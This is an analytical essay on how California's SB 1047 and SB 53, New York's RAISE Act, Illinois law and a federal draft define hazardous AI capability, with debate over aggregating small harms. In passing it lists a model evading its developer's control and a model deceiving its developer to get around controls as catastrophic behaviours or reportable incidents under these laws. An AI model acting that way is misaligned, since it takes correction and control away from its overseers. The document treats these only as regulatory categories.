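# Defining hazardous AI capability in law without covering ordinary uses

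## What a legal definition of hazardous AI capability has to do

Several recent laws and bills on advanced AI single out models that could help someone kill or injure many people, or do damage on the scale of a billion dollars. To write such a law, legislators have to define the dangerous capability. A loose definition would also cover the many other things the same models do, most of which are ordinary.

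Suppose a firm uses an AI model to run its payroll, and an employee spends the wages on materials for a weapon and builds it at home. Suppose also that a person with no training asks the same model how to build that weapon, and the model explains each step. Almost everyone would want a law on hazardous capability to cover the explanation but not the payroll, yet wording that does this is surprisingly hard to find. "Helped to cause the harm" arguably covers both uses, since the wages paid for the materials. "Designed to cause the harm" is too narrow, because it excludes the explanation as well as the payroll.

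### General-purpose models and dual use

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and was not built for a single application. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers train such a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it learns patterns, and then refine it for use. The resulting model can summarise a contract, write software or answer a question about chemistry. Ordinary and harmful uses draw on overlapping skills, so a model that writes working code can also help to write malware.

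The term "general-purpose AI model" entered law with the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act defines it as a model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The European Commission says providers of these models have duties because the models can perform so many tasks and other companies build so many products on them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risk, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

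A model is also different from a system, which is the finished product built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The payroll software in the example is also a system, and quite possibly another company's. Schwab and colleagues point out that duties on a model fall on its developer, while duties on a system can reach whoever deploys it or builds it into a product. Of the 52 definitions they collected, half describe a model and only four describe a system in the AI Act's sense. Most of the others leave unclear whether a rule applies to models or systems.

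Writers on AI policy often call these models "dual-use", a term with two meanings. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace it to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which wanted to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Export control law uses the term in a similar sense. In the EU, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a dual-use item is one that people can use for both civil and military purposes. The US definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, covers items that have civil applications as well as applications in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. In wider debates, the term describes anything with a good or harmless main purpose and a possible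 harmful one, military or not.

Neither sense of "dual-use" identifies dangerous models in particular. Nearly every general-purpose model has both civil and harmful uses, so the label applies to nearly all of them. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) note in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that the "dual-use foundation models" in the 2023 US executive order on AI seem closer to what others call general-purpose models. Even in export law, the label doesn't determine what is regulated, since the US export regulations also cover purely civilian items.

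### Covering too much and covering too little

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases there is no reason to regulate given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it misses cases it should cover. A law on weapons that covered AI models used for payroll would be over-inclusive, and one that covered only models designed as weapons would be under-inclusive. Export controls show that over-inclusion is a normal result of regulating things with several uses. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that EU dual-use controls also cover many benign transfers, such as the software in self-driving cars.

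A rule based on the wrong feature can block harmless uses and miss harmful ones at the same time. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of a word filter on an image generator, which may refuse an innocent request because it contains the phrase "breast stroke" but accept a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Making the filter stricter or looser reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires basing the filter on a better feature.

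Schuett derives the ban on over-inclusion from the principle of proportionality, which binds EU legislators, and the ban on under-inclusion from the plain need for a law to work. Four further requirements complete the list:

- A definition should be precise, so that one can determine clearly whether a case falls under it.
- It should be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge.
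- It should be practicable, meaning that whoever applies it can decide a case with little effort and from information they typically have.
- It should be flexible, and so rest on elements that technical progress is unlikely to overturn soon.

The requirements of precision and understandability have a constitutional basis. EU law requires legal certainty, and in 1926 the US Supreme Court held that a statute violates due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Schuett treats practicability and flexibility as matters of good legislative practice. Schuett drew only on EU and US law and expects other jurisdictions to add requirements.

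The six requirements conflict with one another. "Could help to kill many people" is easy to understand and close to what worries legislators, but a developer cannot readily check whether a system meets that definition. Developers can easily check a number of computing operations, but that number is not itself a harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the task as a compromise between the property that should attract scrutiny and one that can be measured.

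How much over-inclusion is worth accepting depends on the stakes. Anderljung and Hazell, who call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, assess a measure by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuses divided by the total benefit from ordinary uses. The targetedness ratio compares the measure's effect on misuses with its effect on ordinary uses, counting both the share of each that it catches and how much it affects those it catches. The higher the product, the stronger the case for the measure.

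Accurate targeting alone is not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a million is a misuse, and a rule catches 90 per cent of misuses and 1 per cent of ordinary requests. The rule is accurate by most standards, but it stops about ten thousand ordinary requests for every misuse. That is too many if the misuse is writing a spam email, but probably acceptable if it is making a nerve agent.

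### Why a capability does not fix the risk

A law could name a dangerous ability and regulate any system that has it. Schuett scored definitions of this kind against the six requirements and found them both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both physically manipulate their surroundings, but they pose very different risks. Schuett did rate capabilities as precise, because a system often either has an ability or lacks it. That seems right for a robot arm but much less so for "able to help someone make a biological weapon", which comes in degrees and depends on who is asking. A legislature should therefore not assume that a definition based on capabilities will be precise.

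According to Anderljung and Hazell, whether an AI capability leads to harm depends partly on the user. A question about the most effective ways to hack a network may come from a criminal or from a security professional checking the network's defences, and the developer often cannot tell which. Harm also depends on what people do in the physical world. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program for finding new drugs, and changed it to favour toxic molecules instead of penalising them. Within hours they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of which the program predicted would be deadlier than known chemical warfare agents. Somebody would still have had to synthesise and spread them. Gupta and colleagues go further and argue that models alone are not harmful, and that the risk comes from combining a model with particular data and a particular purpose.

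Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions on what someone does with an AI system are nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. Use-based prohibitions are enforced only after harm occurs. That is acceptable for most crimes, because a court can convict the offender and compensate the victim, but a court may be able to do little after an engineered epidemic. Anderljung and Hazell call capability restrictions "a blunt tool" but support them where later measures would not be enough, the possible harm is large and a targeted way to intervene exists. Another, more practical reason to regulate capabilities is that a model's abilities develop in training and carry over into every product built on it, so the maker of a single product may never see them all.

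The definition therefore keeps capability but adds other elements to it. Schuett recommends combining elements such as a technique and an application, as in facial recognition for law enforcement based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). A general-purpose model has no single application to add, so legislators have had to look for other elements, such as the size of the harm or a comparison with what a person could do without the model.

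### Three jobs for one definition

Whether a definition is too wide also depends on the legal consequences of meeting it. A law that covers a whole model affects all of its uses, including payroll. A payroll customer won't notice if the law only requires the developer to publish a safety plan, but may lose the service if the developer must block every use that might contribute to a harm. A definition can serve three separate purposes: determining which developers the law covers, what they must assess and prevent, and who pays after a harm.

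A developer has to be able to tell early, ideally before training begins, whether it is covered. In other fields, coverage depends on figures that a firm already has in its books. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the $500,000 in annual revenue below which US labour law exempts a business from certain record-keeping, and the $250 billion in assets above which a bank faces closer supervision. For deciding who is covered, it matters most that the test is practical, and covering some developers unnecessarily may only mean extra paperwork.

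A definition that determines what developers must assess and prevent has to cover harms that have not yet happened. SB 53 addresses a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, among other harms, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers have to be able to turn such wording into tests. For this purpose, a definition that is too narrow is worse than one that is too broad, because developers have no legal reason to look for dangers it leaves out.

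A court deciding whether a developer must pay for harm looks at a single past event, which it can examine with witnesses and experts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the final text of that California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General seek damages and a fine in proportion to training costs if a developer broke the rules and failed to take reasonable care, and harm resulted. A court can work with vaguer words than an engineer can, but the developer learns what they meant only afterwards.

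The same words can have different effects depending on their function in a statute. Suppose a statute uses the phrase "a harm that the model materially enabled", and a judge reads it broadly enough to include running the payroll of a company whose employee spends his wages on a weapon. If the phrase determines who is covered, the law applies to nearly every developer of a capable model. If it determines what developers must prevent, they have to guard against what their customers' employees do in their private lives, which is impossible. If it determines who pays for harm, the developer owes compensation for a weapon it had nothing to do with.

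In a law that limits liability, a wider definition of the harms covered gives the developer more protection and victims less. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a bill that went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee in May 2026, would free a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published certain safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists among these harms the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage of at least $1 billion. A company that fought for narrow wording in a safety statute would have reason to want wide wording in a bill like this.

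Using one phrase for several purposes, such as assessing models and assigning liability, causes confusion. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* records that, in an early version of the bill, developers had to rule out "hazardous capability", with a margin for safety, before making a "positive safety determination" about a model. The open letter *Blenders Versus Bombs* objected that the same phrase could make model builders liable for what other people did with their models, which no builder could practically prevent. If developers cannot test for the listed harms, the list should be revised. But revising it would not address the objection that developers should not answer for their users, which requires a change to the liability rule.

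### The kinds of test

Legislators and their critics have proposed seven kinds of test for distinguishing hazardous capabilities, such as giving weapon instructions, from ordinary uses, such as running payroll. A single statute often uses several. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as combining tests for the amount of computing, the scale of harm, and "expert-level assistance" with certain weapons.

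- A size-of-harm test counts only harms above a stated number of deaths, injuries or dollars.
- A baseline test compares what people can do with the model and what they could do without it.
- A contribution test turns on how much, or how directly, the model helped to bring the harm about.
- A compute test covers models whose training took more than a stated number of operations.
- A performance test covers models that reach a stated level when somebody evaluates them.
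- A purpose test depends on what the developer made or marketed the model to do.
- A task test exempts listed kinds of ordinary work, such as bookkeeping or translation.

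## The hazardous-capability clause in California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, combined several of these tests in one clause. The bill would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, and the clause defined the "hazardous capability" that those duties addressed. Legislators rewrote the definition several times before the governor vetoed the bill. Much of the wording returned in later laws in California, New York and Illinois.

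### The clause as it stood in March 2024

In Wiener's original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a hazardous capability was a covered model's capability "to be used to enable" any of four harms. The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause" for someone who had no covered model to use. A covered model was, roughly, one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or one that performed about as well. The clause still read the same way in March and April. The four harms were:

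- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously did something that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it;
- other threats to public safety and security of "comparable severity".

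The words "to be used to enable" describe what somebody could do with a model, so a model could have a hazardous capability before anyone had misused it. The word "enable" sets no minimum contribution, so on its own it would cover the payroll example, because the wages enabled the employee to buy materials for the weapon. The comparison in the second half of the clause excluded payroll, because a firm can pay wages with ordinary software and the weapon would have been no harder to build without a covered model.

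The clause compared what someone could do with a covered model to what they could do without any covered model. So if two companies had each trained a covered model that could explain how to make a nerve agent, neither could have argued that its own model made no difference because the other company's was available.

The thresholds for the harms were uneven. "Mass casualties" had no number, while the cyberattack and autonomous-crime items had a dollar figure and no reference to casualties. A cyberattack that killed hundreds of hospital patients but did only $100 million of damage would have had to qualify under "comparable severity". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, called the dollar figure "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in preliminary testing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. That seems right, since a developer can test whether a model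 can break into a power company's network, but the damage depends on which network an attacker picks and how long the power stays off. The institute wanted to drop the figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, and to count property damage from weapons as well as casualties.

The "comparable severity" category let the bill cover dangers that nobody had thought to list. It also required developers who wanted to certify a model as safe to rule out harms the bill did not name.

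Under a second paragraph of the definition, an ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. Modification included further training, giving the model tools or data, and removing its safeguards. A model that refused every question about nerve agents would therefore still have had a hazardous capability if experts could remove the refusals and get useful answers. This was a sensible precaution for a model that others could download or steal, since they could make the same changes. But it meant the definition applied to what a model could be made to do, which may be very different from what its ordinary users see.

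### The limited duty exemption

A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that its model had no hazardous capability. The February text called this a "positive safety determination" and required the developer of a new covered model to decide, before training began, whether it could make one. The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had such a capability or came close to having one, even after later modification. In April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional by replacing "shall" with "may".

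Developers could not test a model before it existed, so the bill let them rely on comparisons with existing models. Under the April text, a planned model qualified for the exemption if it would score lower than a suitable comparison model on all the relevant benchmarks and would have no greater general capability. The comparison model could be one that already had the exemption, or one that was too small for the bill to cover and "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. This mostly helped developers whose models were behind the frontier.

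A developer claiming the exemption had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. If it claimed the exemption wrongly but in good faith, it still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. A developer that could not claim the exemption could train its model only after protecting it against theft, building in a way to shut it down and writing a safety protocol. It then tested the finished model and could claim the exemption if the results were good enough.

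The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies said SB 1047 created a "catch-22", because developers had to assess a model before training it but could not assess it until it was trained. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the bill only required developers to determine whether they could make the safety determination. It expected that most could not and would go ahead with the safeguards in place. The committee read the text more accurately, but the objection persisted.

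In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption. Its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), called it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not exist. The committee also thought that a bill that treated models above a certain size as inherently risky should not exempt some of them entirely. The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to assess its risks, even if the model was well behind its competitors. By June, however, the bill covered a newly trained model only if its computing also cost more than $100 million, which reduced the number of developers affected.

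### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The bill that reached the privacy committee in June already included some fixes to the definition. It now made the comparison with having no covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", so exempt models counted among the resources people already had. The autonomous-crime item now referred to a human "with the necessary mental state", presumably because many crimes require intent and it is unclear what intent would mean for a model. That item also required bodily harm, theft of property or harm to property.

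The committee then replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout. The bill had used both terms, and its definition of critical harm referred to the list of harms under hazardous capability. The new definition covered listed harms "caused or enabled" by a covered model or a derivative of one, such as a modified copy. The committee deleted the paragraph on modification by experts, but developers still had to assess the risks from modified copies. It also added mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous-crime items. This addressed part of the Future of Life Institute's complaint, although the $500 million figure stayed and property damage from weapons still did not count.

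The most important change was the removal of the comparison with what someone could do without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not have covered because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors said they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore replaced the comparison with an exclusion for harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

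The committee called the new exclusion imperfect. It said the exclusion gave AI developers some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the US law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post. It also said the exclusion did not address online information that had originally come from another advanced model. The exclusion did not apply to the payroll example either, because running a payroll is a service rather than information. The June text also lacked the comparison that had kept payroll outside the clause, so on a literal reading it covered more ordinary help than the March text had.

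Amendments in August partly corrected this by changing "enabled" to "materially enabled". Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. If a criminal modified a safe model to make it dangerous, but could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, ordinary tort law would not hold the original developer responsible for the harm. The amendment made clear that the bill would not either.

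The August amendments also changed the exclusion for public information, so that it applied only to what an ordinary person could reasonably access. Calvin gave the example of a model that draws on obscure virology papers to help someone assemble and release a bioweapon. Every paper might be public, but it takes an expert to combine them, so the harm would still count. The final text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), had three exclusions:

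- harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives;
- harms from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause or materially enable the harm;
- harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

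The final bill also narrowed two of the harms. A cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out or provided "precise instructions" for it. Autonomous conduct counted only if the model acted with limited human oversight and the conduct amounted to a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or to soliciting or aiding such a crime. The bill kept the "comparable severity" category in slightly different words, and the $500 million figure with a provision for inflation.

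The change of term moved capability from the bill's definition into the developer's duties. Before releasing a covered model, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The change made the bill easier to read but did not make this assessment easier to carry out.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wanted a solution that was based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and could keep pace with the technology. He was criticizing the bill's whole approach, which gave drafters little help with wording the harms. Newsom then convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI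 Policy*.

### SB 53 and the end of "dangerous capability"

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required developers to publish how they manage severe risks and did not prohibit the release of any model. The July 2025 version used two linked definitions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A "catastrophic risk" was a risk that "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability" would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A "dangerous capability" was a model's capacity to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, conduct or assist in a cyberattack, commit certain serious crimes with limited human intervention, or evade the control of its developer or user.

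By September the legislature had merged the two definitions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the merger among several changes that narrowed the bill to address the concerns of its opponents. The law as enacted, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has only "catastrophic risk". It covers the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

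- it provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The merger changed the definition. Under the July text, a model that helped a human hacker had a dangerous capability. Under the enacted text, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal has a model plan an attack on a power grid and supervises every step, the attack therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however large the damage. The final text of SB 1047 would have covered that attack if the model had given precise instructions and the damage had been large enough. The gap is serious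 because skilled attackers may well prefer to supervise their tools.

SB 53's lower casualty threshold broadened the definition to include smaller disasters. But the bill also dropped "scheme, or course of conduct" and kept only "single incident", which restricts adding separate harms together. It has no category for harms of comparable severity, so a kind of disaster it doesn't list does not count, whatever its size.

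Like the final SB 1047, SB 53 has three exclusions. The first covers information that the public can already find elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", as long as the other source is not a foundation model, SB 53's term for a general-purpose model. SB 53 drops the reference to an ordinary person, but the virology example would probably be treated the same way, because a set of separate papers is hardly similar in form to a worked-out plan. The exclusion also deals better with AI-generated material online, because it disregards foundation models of any size as sources, while SB 1047 disregarded only covered models and their derivatives. The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

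A separate section excludes losses in the value of equity, such as a fall in a company's share price, from damage to property. Property under the law includes intangible property, so without this exclusion a drop in share price after bad news about a model might have counted as a billion-dollar loss even if nothing had been destroyed.

Although the term "dangerous capability" is gone, the law still depends on someone defining such capabilities. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for identifying capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The legislature defined the harm but left each large developer to define the capabilities that could cause it. Developers can write more precise thresholds than a legislature could and revise them as models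 improve. But developers can also set different thresholds, and the law provides no common standard for choosing between them.

Every year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers. The duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The law's whistleblower section repeats that definition with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", so certain employees of a frontier developer can also report a danger from one of its smaller models.

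### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began with wording close to that of SB 1047. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the original bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning an event that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to be caused or materially enabled in specific ways, such as through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on the condition that the legislature would amend it to be closer to California's law.

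In March 2026, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the original article. Apart from trivial details, its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's, including the single-incident requirement, the three model behaviours, the three exclusions and the rule on lost equity value. The amendment lowered the casualty threshold from at least 100 to more than 50.

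Law firms and policy analysts disagree about whether the amendment added the computing threshold. Pozza, Scott and White, of the law firm Wiley, list it among the additions. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original act already applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Both accounts may be right in a sense, because the amendment replaced the whole article, which makes every definition in it formally new. In substance, the amended text keeps the threshold for operations, drops the one for training cost and uses annual revenue of more than $500 million to identify large developers. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

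The table compares the main versions of the definition in California. Its last column also applies to the amended RAISE Act.

| Element | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted; RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk, involving a dangerous capability | Catastrophic risk |
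| People harmed | Mass casualties, for weapons only | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million, except for weapons | At least $500 million, except for weapons | At least $500 million, except for weapons | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, not counting lost equity value |
| Number of events | For cyberattacks, one incident or several related ones | For cyberattacks, one incident or several related ones | For cyberattacks, one attack or a series | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
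| Link to the model | "Used to enable" | "Caused or enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" | "Materially contribute" |
| What is available without the model | Harm must be significantly more difficult without a covered model | Excludes publicly accessible information | Excludes information an ordinary person can reasonably access | No provision | Excludes information accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form |
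| Help with a cyberattack by humans | Covered | Covered | Covered if the model gives precise instructions | Covered | Not covered |
| Unlisted harms of comparable severity | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Abilities that appear after modification | In the definition | In the duties on modified copies | In the duties on modified copies | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |

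### Illinois and the federal draft

Illinois followed with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers certain risks of death, serious injury or major property damage from frontier models, and the harm must come from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal proposal, treats this definition as similar to those in California and New York. The Illinois law differs more in what it requires of developers, notably independent audits.

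The federal proposal is the Great American AI Act of 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft for comment, not as a bill before Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum was unsure whether the draft would advance in that form.

The draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matches those in the state laws, but it does not require the harm to arise from a single incident. The draft covers a narrower group of developers, because even an ordinary "frontier developer" must have more than $50 million in revenue. The state laws use revenue only to identify large developers.

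The draft also changes which events developers must report as a "critical safety incident". In California and New York, for example, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The draft doesn't require actual harm, but it leaves out incidents, included in the state laws, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

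These differences would matter more if Congress passed the draft, because it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 to be among the laws most affected. The state definitions, including the rule that the harm must come from a single incident, could then have much less legal effect.

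## When many small harms add up to the legal threshold

A law with a threshold of $500 million in damage could cover many small harms as well as disasters, if the damage is added together. In 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that ordinary crime would reach that figure every year. Pope was worried about open models, which anyone can download and modify, but the argument applies to any popular model.

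### Pope's calculation

The FBI put reported cybercrime losses in 2023 at about $12.5 billion. Pope assumed that future losses would be similar and that about 5 per cent of cybercriminals would use the most capable open model at the time. Five per cent of $12.5 billion is $625 million, which is above the $500 million threshold. Pope concluded that the bill would in effect ban any open model better than those already available, even if the model did not increase the damage at all.

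Besides the two numbers, the argument needs five premises:

- The criminals who use the model cause about 5 per cent of the losses, and not just 5 per cent of the crimes.
- The whole loss from a crime counts as harm that the model enabled. Pope's example was a harmless email-writing model whose emails fraudsters use to carry malware.
- Losses from unrelated crimes count together.
- Any financial loss is the right kind of harm.
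- A developer cannot openly release a model that has a hazardous capability. The bill only required reasonable safeguards, but people who download a model can usually remove them.

Pope's estimate of total losses now looks low. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts reported losses at $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26 per cent in a year. Five per cent of that is $1.04 billion, which would exceed even the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. A model would now reach $500 million if it were involved in only 2.4 per cent of reported losses, down from 4 per cent in 2023.

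The 5 per cent was a guess, but we can now compare it with some data. In its report for 2025, the FBI counted AI-related scams for the first time and found 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*. That is 4.3 per cent of all reported losses, but it covers every AI tool that criminals used, so the share of any one open model must be smaller.

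The FBI's figure is probably too low, since many victims never report the crime and others cannot tell that a voice or profile was fake. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for unreported crimes and estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). If criminals used a single model for about 8 per cent of that AI-enabled fraud, the losses would reach $500 million. Pope's arithmetic is therefore plausible, and the argument depends mostly on its legal premises.

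When a law adds unrelated crimes together, the total partly measures how popular a model is. If one model has ten times as many users as another, criminals will probably use it in about ten times as many crimes, even if it is no more dangerous in any one person's hands. The total is also very hard for a developer to test for, since no test before release can show how many people will use a model to write phishing emails.

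### Which losses the bill counted

Zvi Mowshowitz, who broadly supported SB 1047, replied that Pope had counted the wrong losses. The bill required both $500 million in losses and a specific cause, either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or autonomous crime by a model. Mowshowitz pointed out that meeting only one requirement was not enough. A phishing scam that cost its victims $500 million would not qualify, and neither would a million scams that cost $500 each.

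This is a good answer to most of Pope's $12.5 billion. In the FBI's more recent figures, little of the total comes from anything like an attack on infrastructure. According to IC3, the FBI centre that collects the complaints, the largest losses in 2025 came from investment fraud ($8.6 billion), business email compromise ($3 billion) and fake technical support ($2.1 billion). In business email compromise, criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send them money. Among the ten largest categories, the closest to an infrastructure attack were two kinds of data breach. Together they cost about $1.7 billion, and most of those breaches probably did not involve infrastructure either.

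The reply works for scams that people run with some help from a model, but it is weaker for autonomous crime. An AI agent that found victims, deceived them and collected the money by itself would be committing theft autonomously. The March 2024 text required incidents to be related for cyberattacks but not for autonomous crime, so, read literally, it let a prosecutor add up every theft committed by copies of the same model.

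The "comparable severity" category is a bigger gap, because the bill never explained how to compare an unlisted harm with the listed ones. If severity were measured only in dollars, $625 million of phishing losses would be severe enough. Mowshowitz thought this reading must be wrong, because it would make the limits on the cyberattack and autonomous-crime items pointless. Courts generally try to read a statute so that every part has some effect. According to Inside Global Tech, the final bill referred to "other grave harms", a phrase that also suggests something worse than many small thefts.

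Mowshowitz thought an unlisted harm had to be either unusually sudden and severe, such as a very large riot, or much larger than $500 million. But he accepted that many medical errors or malware emails might qualify if together they did billions of dollars of damage that would not otherwise have happened. His reading therefore raises the threshold for scattered harms without excluding them. Five per cent of the Consumer Federation's estimate is $7.4 billion, although losses that would have happened anyway would not count.

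### Acute and concentrated harm

Mowshowitz thought the bill was clear enough but suggested an amendment, mostly to reassure people. An unlisted harm would count only if it was "acute and concentrated" and not the diffuse downside of a dual-use capability that does more good than harm. His example of a diffuse downside was occasional medical mistakes from a model sharing mostly useful information.

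Suppose an assistant answers a billion health questions a year, and one answer in ten million leads to a serious injury. That is 100 injured people a year, twice the threshold in SB 53, even if the assistant also persuades many thousands of others to see a doctor in time. A law that treated the 100 injuries as a catastrophe would apply to any medical assistant with enough users, however careful its developer was. The amendment would exclude these injuries because they happen one at a time, in different places, as a by-product of something useful.

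The reference to net benefit could cause trouble if a court applied it too widely, because nearly every ability of a general-purpose model, including knowledge of virology, does more good than harm in normal use. The amendment avoids this by excluding only the diffuse harms of a useful ability. If a model's knowledge of virology helped someone start an epidemic, the epidemic would still count toward the threshold, however many vaccines that knowledge had helped develop.

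"Acute" and "concentrated" are also less clear than they look. An engineered epidemic might kill people in a hundred countries over two years, which is neither sudden nor in one place. Mowshowitz's amendment would not have excluded it, since he applied the two words only to the "comparable severity" category and the bill listed biological weapons separately. But a legislature that copied them into its general definition of catastrophe might exclude one of the disasters it most wanted to prevent. In both an engineered epidemic and an attack on a power grid, a few acts cause the harm, even if it then spreads, so it would be safer to require that the cause be concentrated rather than the harm.

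### Related incidents and single incidents

The legislature never adopted Mowshowitz's words, but Pope's calculation fails under SB 53's "single incident" rule, because no one would call a year of cybercrime by thousands of unconnected criminals one incident. The rule also excludes scattered medical mistakes. But the law's text, as AGORA reproduces it, does not define "incident", just as SB 1047 did not define "related". The missing definition matters most for harms with one origin and many victims.

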